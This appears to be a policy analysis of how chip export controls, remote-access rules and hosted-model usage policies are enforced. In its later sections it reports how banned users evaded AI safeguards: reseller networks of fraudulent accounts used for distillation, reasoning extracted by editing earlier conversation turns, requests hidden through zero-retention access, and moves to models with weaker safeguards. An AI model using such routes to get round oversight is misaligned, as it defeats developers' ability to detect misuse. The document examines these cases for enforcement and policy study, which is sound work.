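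The draft law would allow location checks through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in strength. An attestation is another signed statement from the company under suspicion, whereas a signed signal from the chip depends much less on the owner's honesty. The law's effect would therefore depend largely on which option the Commerce Department chose to require.

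The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence from some customers weakens the claim of infeasibility, at least for identifying the country a chip is in. Proving that the system resists a determined owner is technically harder.

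For its inspection option, the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits have to be random or at very short notice, since a company could otherwise move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the allegations about Company-1 support it. However, BIS would have difficulty arranging surprise visits because it normally notifies the foreign government or the buyer. Advance consent to inspections, as in the German certificate, would make short-notice visits easier.

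As of early December 2026, the bill was not law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defense bill on December 3. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad after that. Unless Congress changes this, inspectors would still have to do most of the checking of servers already in foreign warehouses.

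### Copied weights

None of these methods works for copied weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector finds nothing missing. The inspector can confirm that a company's file exactly matches the developer's version, but cannot tell from this whether other copies exist.

The sampling formula can't be used either, because it requires a list of units to sample from, and no one has a list of the copies of a model that anybody can download. Cryptographic identity works for chips because the secret key is extremely hard to extract, but it fails for these models because anything a developer hides in a file of weights is copied with the file. A developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on particular chips, but they would then no longer be open weights.

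## Rented computing power and the duty to know the customer

With only a rental contract and an internet connection, a company in Beijing could be training a language model on 500 AI servers in a Malaysian data centre, even if an inspector found every server genuine and in the right place.

Until November 2026, US export law generally allowed this, although it restricted the same company from buying the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country, wherever the company is located. The listed countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes, including China.

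The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies have used data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train their models, according to *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

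### Who can see the tenant

Suppose a chip maker supplies a server manufacturer, which sells 250 servers to a data centre. The data centre rents all 2,000 chips in them to a reseller, and the reseller rents 1,500 of those to a tenant. Each company knows its own customer but not much about that customer's customers.

| Party | What it can observe | What it usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales to each manufacturer; the country a chip is in, if the owner runs monitoring software | Who rents the chips |
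| Server manufacturer | The buyer, the delivery address, requests for repairs | Whether the buyer rents the servers out, and to whom |
| Data centre | Chips rented to each customer, payments, power use, volume of network traffic | Who is behind a reseller; what the software does |
| Reseller | The tenant's name, payments and hours of use | Who owns the tenant; what the software does |
| Tenant | Its own owners, data and software | — |

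The reseller knows the most about the tenant but may have the least to lose. It owns no servers, so if the data centre closes its account, it can start again under another name. The chip maker can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, which a data centre would take seriously, but the chip maker doesn't know who the tenant is.

### What counts as significant computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Its main provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips and servers anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give a significant volume of computing power to a company from a listed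 country.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

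990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The threshold is therefore about 95 servers with eight H200s each. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the TPP, so about 330 B200 chips are enough to reach it.

A tenant can train a large model while staying below this limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. With 760 chips, that run would take about five months. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips for a new model would be far above the limit.

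An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's computing between two connected sites, because the threshold also applies across "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work between them. The outcome is less clear if a tenant rents 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators, none of which would see the total. Training one model across five sites is slow because the machines must constantly exchange updates, but running a finished model is easy to divide because each user's request can go to a different site.

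### What the data centre has to find out

The rule covers indirect access, so going through a reseller does not remove the licence requirement. If the tenant in the example above has a parent company in Beijing and is renting H200s, its 1,500 chips amount to almost 24 million TPP, twice the threshold, but only the reseller has dealt with the tenant.

The Bureau of Industry and Security places a duty on data centres, as well as chip exporters, to investigate their customers. Whether a licence is required depends on the location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent, but the duty to investigate extends to any stake held from a listed country, even through another company. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore tenant, that alone doesn't trigger the licence requirement, but the data centre is still supposed to find out about the investor. This makes sense because a minority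 shareholder may have a side agreement that gives it control.

A data centre whose customer is a reseller will probably meet its duty to know the customer by contract. It can require the reseller to identify every large tenant and its owners, and to impose the same duty on any further reseller. The data centre has a stronger reason to enforce this flow-down obligation than most AI developers have to enforce theirs, because it could lose its own supply of chips.

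The rule also applies if a data centre starts giving significant computing power to a company from a listed country after the chips arrive. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. A data centre that bought used servers from a bankrupt competitor, for example, would still have to follow the export rule. A private contract normally cannot bind someone who never agreed to it, which is why Company C escaped Developer A's licence.

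The legal basis is less obvious. Export rules treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item does not move. A data centre operator might reply that Congress never gave BIS authority to regulate the renting of computing power. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would authorise BIS to regulate remote access and issue penalties. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The operator could argue that the House would not have needed the bill if BIS already had that authority. BIS would answer that it is regulating the chips and their use, which its existing law covers.

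That choice may leave a gap within the United States. The new requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia.

### Existing customers and exemptions

Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would badly hurt a growing company that needs new chips every year. But an operator that has all the chips it wants might keep serving these customers without a licence, at least until its machines need replacing.

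Even the legal status of past rentals is in dispute. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security told bona fide data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore hesitate to apply for a licence, since the application would describe its past business in detail.

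The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on reporting and due diligence, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

The separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries applies no matter who rents the chips. The exemption for US-headquartered buyers depends on reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore receive chips at its Malaysian data centre without this licence, but the remote-access rule still applies if it rents too many of them to a Chinese customer.

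BIS also threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives the Malaysian government, for example, a reason to care about resellers that American officials will never visit.

### Earlier attempts to identify the user

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify the people who ultimately owned each account. The proposal also included a flow-down obligation, because providers would have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran the same kind of program.

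A second part of the proposed rule would have required reports when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The executive order behind it set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. 760 H200s running at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers would need more than ten years to perform that many, so the 2026 threshold covers much smaller customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The proposal was also narrower because it covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own servers would have had no duty under it.

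The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in the last days of the Biden administration as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, relied on the buyer's promise instead. For certain sales, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a list of 18 allied countries and territories, including by renting out access to them, according to a summary on JD Supra. For shipments above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the certificate before export. This directly addressed the gap between where chips are located and who uses them, since a data centre in Spain could not rent its chips to a company in Beijing without breaking its promise. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no evidence of how buyers would have behaved.

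In January 2026 the United States began considering licences to sell H200 chips to China case by case. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify to the Bureau of Industry and Security, among other things, that its sales to China and Macau will not exceed half its US sales of the same product, and that the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The application must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

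The most rigorous check is on the hardware. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must choose and test a sample of chips from each shipment to confirm that they are no faster than the application states. The laboratory can measure speed without relying on the buyer's word. To check the remote users, BIS starts with a list from the exporter, which probably got it from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but the buyer can quickly add a new customer after delivery.

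Oddly, after the January rule, BIS could consider a Shanghai company's application for H200s in China case by case, but would presumptively refuse the same chips for the company's data centre in Malaysia.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing some of them on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations. The investigation concerns possible diversion of hardware, which US law already prohibited when Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

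According to a timeline published by the Justice and Commerce departments and summarised by EconoTimes, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. Democrats on two House committees have asked whether Commerce's inquiry was halted and whether Nvidia contacted the investigators. They demanded documents by December 1, 2026.

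Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and had seen a small commercial cloud of a kind that US rules allowed. It said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products.

Both Nvidia's account and the suspicions about Megaspeed's customers could be true. If the visitors found the chips they were looking for, that would be good evidence against smuggling, but it wouldn't show who was renting the chips. Under the law at the time, Nvidia had little reason to object to Chinese tenants. The description of Megaspeed's business as "small" is harder to reconcile with the reported deals. At $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server, $12 billion would buy 24,000 to 40,000 servers, which need roughly 240 to 400 megawatts, not counting cooling. Some of those deals may have come later or never led to deliveries, but an auditor could compare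 Megaspeed's electricity bills with its purchases without relying on anyone's description of the business.

Nvidia's visits are also weaker evidence than an outside audit because Nvidia profited from the sales. A supplier with a financial interest in sales to a customer should not be the one to inspect that customer.

The sources disagree about Megaspeed's nationality. Johnson calls it a Chinese company, while Stan and EconoTimes describe it as based in Singapore. If its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, exporters had needed a licence to supply it since November 2023, wherever it put the chips and whoever rented them. If it was truly a Singapore company, they generally did not need one in 2025, and it could rent to Chinese tenants. Checking its ownership at the time of the first order would therefore have been more useful than repeatedly inspecting the server rooms.

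### What billing and traffic reveal

A data centre operator always knows how many chips it has rented to each customer because it bills for them. It needs no other technical information to apply the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could use this kind of routine information to help regulators find large training runs without reading customers' data.

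A bill for rented chips does not show what the customer used them for. Renting 2,000 H200s for 60 days comes to 2.9 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for training V3. The customer could have trained a similar model, or used an existing one to answer questions from the public.

Network traffic can help distinguish training a large model from running a chatbot. During training, a company's machines exchange updates at a steady rate for weeks, pausing regularly to save their progress. Little of this traffic leaves the building. A chatbot exchanges many small messages with the outside world, and its traffic rises and falls with its users' waking hours. Power use often follows the same patterns.

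The recommender exemption is harder to check, because a video company also trains its recommender on large clusters. Older recommender systems spend much of their time looking up stored information about users and products, so they look different from language models. Some newer ones use the same basic design as language models, so a data centre would struggle to tell the two apart from outside.

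A tenant can also disguise its work, for example by sending meaningless traffic to the internet during the day or dividing a job between several accounts. Both make training slower or more expensive, but a company with no other way to get the chips may accept that.

### The cost to honest customers

Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers if forbidden training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are forbidden, and its software catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag 19 forbidden jobs and about 200 permitted ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

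To resolve those alarms, the provider would have to ask customers what they were doing or look at their software. Many customers would move to a provider that asked fewer questions, because a hospital may be working with patient records and an AI company's training code may be its most valuable secret. Some customers couldn't be inspected anyway, because a tenant who rents a whole machine controls its operating system, and confidential computing can hide a chip's memory even from the chip's owner. Nvidia's tracking software uses the same confidential computing features to prove a chip's identity, so a data centre that turned them off to watch its tenants would also make its chips harder to track.

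The provider can learn a good deal without reading any code. Suppose the reseller with 2,000 chips says it serves 300 small businesses in Singapore, but 1,500 of the chips run a single steady job for two months. That looks like one large customer. The provider can ask the reseller for that customer's name and owners, and suspend the 1,500 chips if it gets no credible answer.

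## What the supplier of a hosted model can see and shut off

A company that rents out chips can count how many a customer uses, but it usually can't tell what the customer is computing. A developer that hosts its own model receives the text of every request and can refuse to answer. If Company C had paid Developer A for access to a hosted model instead of downloading the weights, Developer A would have a contract with C and a record of the employee messages C fed into the model, and it could close C's account the same day.

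### From sign-up to suspension

Enforcement starts when C opens an account with a name, an email address, a payment card and an internet address that suggests where C is. The developer can then refuse customers by location. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse access from China, and Anthropic also refuses the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The location check is weak by itself because customers can hide where they are with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs before OpenAI banned them for covert propaganda. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic can now demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country,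 and it bans accounts that fail this check.

Once C starts using the model, the developer can log its requests and run them through classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of misuse. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag the account for a human investigator, who looks at its wider history. Investigators can also get leads from outside partners and public sources, both of which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists alongside the company's own detection tools. If the investigator confirms a breach, the developer can warn C, suspend it or ban it. Anthropic's help pages list repeated violations of the usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service as grounds for a ban. Banned users can appeal.

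Developer A could still miss C's surveillance tool, because a request to summarise a batch of office messages looks like ordinary work. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 fake people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of a normal role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes. These tasks were mundane, but in briefings to a director the same user openly discussed how to get around European trade controls. In both cases an investigator had to look at many requests together, which is harder when C reaches the model through somebody else.

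### What each intermediary hides

| How C reaches the model | What Developer A can see | What Developer A can shut off |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | C's account details and requests | C's account |
| Cloud partner | Often neither, though the partner may run its own checks | The model for everyone on the platform, or C alone if the partner cooperates |
| Application that pools its users | The requests, all under the application's account | The whole application, or one user if the application identifies its users |
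| Zero-retention contract | Requests only while the model processes them | C's account |
| Isolated government system | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | Nothing it has already delivered |

Claude Gov belongs in the last row because Anthropic can neither monitor it nor switch it off. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers many developers' models, is an example of a cloud partner. By default, Amazon doesn't store prompts or share them with the developers, who cannot access the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that Amazon may use automated tools to look for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. Some developers also make human review a condition of offering their models, in which case AWS staff review the content without showing it to the developer.

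Such a condition does more than a clause that tells the cloud company to repeat a list of forbidden uses, because it requires the cloud company to look for breaches. But it also splits the evidence between the cloud company and the developer. If C sends half its requests through Bedrock and half through a direct account, Amazon and Developer A each see only half of C's activity.

Anthropic tried to get a fuller view of how people used its strongest models when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It told customers that prompts and answers would be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, including those of its cloud partners. Bedrock customers had to enable a data-sharing setting (InfoQ, 2026). Businesses with strict confidentiality rules objected, and Anthropic dropped the retention requirement less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data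 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring misuse without keeping customers' prompts. Such a system can catch a dangerous request as it arrives, but it is probably less useful to an investigator who gets a tip in July and wants to know what C was asking in May.

A developer can withdraw a model from everyone without seeing any prompts. Three days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke all users' access to it and to a related model, citing a US export-control directive. To cut off only C, Developer A would need somebody to tell it what C was doing.

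With a pooled application, Developer A receives the prompts but may not know who wrote them. Suppose an application has 50,000 users behind one account, and three of them use it for fraud. Developer A can detect the fraud, but closing the account would also cut off the 49,997 innocent users. It will normally ask the application's maker to find and remove the three, which works if the maker is honest.

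Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its own Kimi models. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. This customer was an unwitting downstream user of Claude and could hardly have followed Anthropic's usage policy while believing the model was Kimi.

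### How many accounts developers have closed

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). Earlier editions of the page gave 1.1 million for July to December 2024 (February 2025), 690,000 for January to June 2025 (August 2025) and 1.45 million for July to December 2025 (January 2026). The latest figure is almost eight times the previous one.

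The page doesn't break the total down by reason, so it may include both scammers and people whose only violation was signing up from an unsupported country. The total also counts accounts rather than people, and one reseller can control thousands of accounts.

Users appealed 398,000 of the latest bans and won about 11% of those appeals (42,000), up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. These rates don't measure how often bans are mistaken overall, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal. Honest users probably appeal more often than people who open accounts in bulk with stolen cards and can simply open more.

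OpenAI instead counts networks, and had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024 (OpenAI, 2025). These included networks used for scams, cyberattacks, covert influence operations and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover fraud victims' money. Anthropic's September report covers a similar range of misuse, along with weapons development, biological misuse and distillation. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, so the report is a poor guide to which kinds of misuse are most common.

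The number of bans is not enough to work out how many breaches the developer missed. If Anthropic's 11.4 million bans were all correct and covered 95% of the accounts that broke its rules, there were 12 million such accounts. If they covered 10%, there were 114 million. The eightfold rise in bans is just as ambiguous, since it could reflect more misuse, better detection or more users. The bans themselves could also have contributed, if resellers opened new accounts to replace the ones they lost.

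Tips from outside could help a developer estimate *p*. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Suppose other companies reported 100 accounts to OpenAI that turned out to belong to scammers, and OpenAI's own systems had already flagged 60 of them. OpenAI could then estimate that it catches about 60% of scammers. The true figure would be lower if every company tends to notice the same careless scammers, but publishing even a rough estimate alongside the number of bans would make that number far more informative.

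### Distillation through resellers

Anthropic's regional ban should have kept out the three Chinese developers that it accused in February 2026 of training on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they got around the ban through commercial resellers, which ran large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms. The 16 million exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

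MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three wanted to copy Claude's strongest abilities, such as coding and using software tools.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns by comparing accounts. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic used metadata from the requests to trace these accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's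 release.

Anthropic holds most of this evidence and has a commercial interest in the accusation. TechInformed observed that the company also used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Still, Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, and its competitors have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

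In response, Anthropic built new classifiers, shared technical clues with other developers and cloud companies, and tightened its checks on the kinds of account that resellers most often abused, such as those for education and start-ups. The distillation continued, and by September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. The largest, by Alibaba, allegedly involved 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the total for all three campaigns in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Closing accounts was evidently not enough, because when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

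Anthropic had more success when it reduced what each account could collect. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially valuable for training a competitor. Claude now summarises this reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic has made it harder for new accounts to extract the full text by editing earlier parts of a conversation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had cut data harvesting by about 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning.

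Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the figure would overstate the fall if some distillers had found a route it doesn't watch. Even so, the reported fall came only after Anthropic changed what the model reveals, although its terms already prohibited this conduct in February and allowed it to close accounts without going to court.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on August 15, and on September 25 it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

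Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers did not look at the stored files and relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

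Microsoft presumably had some of these records before the article appeared, since it bills customers for storage. But billing records show how much a customer stores and where, and a broadcaster's video archive might produce similar ones. The Guardian's sources knew what the files contained, and from that Microsoft could tell which records mattered. Microsoft could not find this out for itself because it had promised its customers privacy. Most of them want that promise, for much the same reasons that businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

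Microsoft cut off some of the services Unit 8200 had been using seven weeks after the article was published. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so Microsoft's decision probably didn't deprive it of them. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

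Microsoft kept its other Israeli business, including cybersecurity work. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter urging the company to suspend any business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

Once Microsoft had the facts, it could cite a rule in its terms that applied to every customer and stop the services without asking a court. That rule was already in force while the unit was storing the calls, but it had no visible effect until journalists reported what was in the files.

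### Where suspended users go

Critics can argue that suspension only moves misuse elsewhere, as may have happened with Unit 8200's recordings. Some suspended users return to the same developer. An operator that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days. The operator's platform had given life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, partly through a zero-retention service that hid their requests.

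How well a ban works against such an operator depends on how quickly the developer notices the breach and how hard it is to open a new account. If the developer takes *D* days to detect and ban the operator, who then takes *R* days to return, the operator has access for a fraction *D*/(*D* + *R*) of the time. If detection takes 30 days and returning takes three, this is 91%. Cutting detection to three days reduces it to 50%. If an identity check also stretches the return to 30 days, it falls to 9%.

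Others turn to a different model. The life-science platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, one of the seven developers in Anthropic's September report, gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards got in the way. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of the groups it bans appear to use several companies' models.

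Users refused by a hosted model can turn to open-weight models, which no developer can shut off once they are running on users' own machines. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on local machines. The campaign went ahead despite the refusal but seems to have achieved little. The most popular of its memes that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

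Some users don't consider the alternatives good enough. Alibaba has its own Qwen models but allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. The two propaganda groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 also used ChatGPT when they could have downloaded a Chinese model, though OpenAI does not know why.

These cases show that some banned users move to other models, but not how often. A developer learns that a banned user has moved only if the user comes back, mentions it or turns up at a company that shares information. The developer can't tell someone who has switched to a downloaded model from someone who has given up. Developers could compare their lists of banned users to estimate how many move from one hosted model to another, but nobody could do the same for moves to open-weight models.

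How much a suspension constrains a user probably depends on the task. A laboratory that wants to copy the best available model needs access to that model. Company C only needs to search employees' messages for complaints, which it could do with a model it downloads the same evening.

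## When a military customer rejects the usage limits

The US Department of War tried to change Anthropic's usage policy rather than evade it or switch to a downloaded model. It told the company to delete the policy's last two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused, the department moved to exclude it from the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts under different statutes, winning in one and losing in the other.

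Neither side disputes that the two prohibitions in Claude Gov's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not update a deployed model the way a software company updates a program. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department would test before approving.

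The department had accepted this arrangement for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its own files record no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

### From a contract term to a blacklist

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow all lawful uses of Claude by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

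Under an "any lawful use" term, the customer must still obey the law, but its lawyers, not the supplier, decide which uses are off limits. Suppose an intelligence office lawfully buys the location records of 10 million phones and asks Claude to work out where each owner lives and works. Anthropic would probably call this mass surveillance, but the office would need only a legal opinion that the analysis is permitted. A subcontractor three tiers down would have the same freedom, because the term covers the whole chain.

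Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the department different reasons for the two prohibitions. He argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

The department also had a practical worry. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. If that is what they proposed, it would have worked poorly for an officer with only minutes to decide. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

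Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, the department would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the department cannot do without it.

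Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identified the two legal authorities that the department invoked. The two are very similar, but the differences in their wording mattered.

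| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
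| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

### The department's own flow-down

On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. The ban applied to all contracts with defense companies, and officials were to write it into current and future ones. The department used its contracts to keep Claude out of its suppliers' military work, just as it uses them to impose cybersecurity rules.

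Hegseth's announcement went much further than either statute. Taken literally, it would have stopped a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude to draft job advertisements. Government lawyers later conceded that the announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. They also conceded, according to A&O Shearman, another law firm, that a contractor with a general licence for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could use it to write software for a national security system without violating the section 3252 designation.

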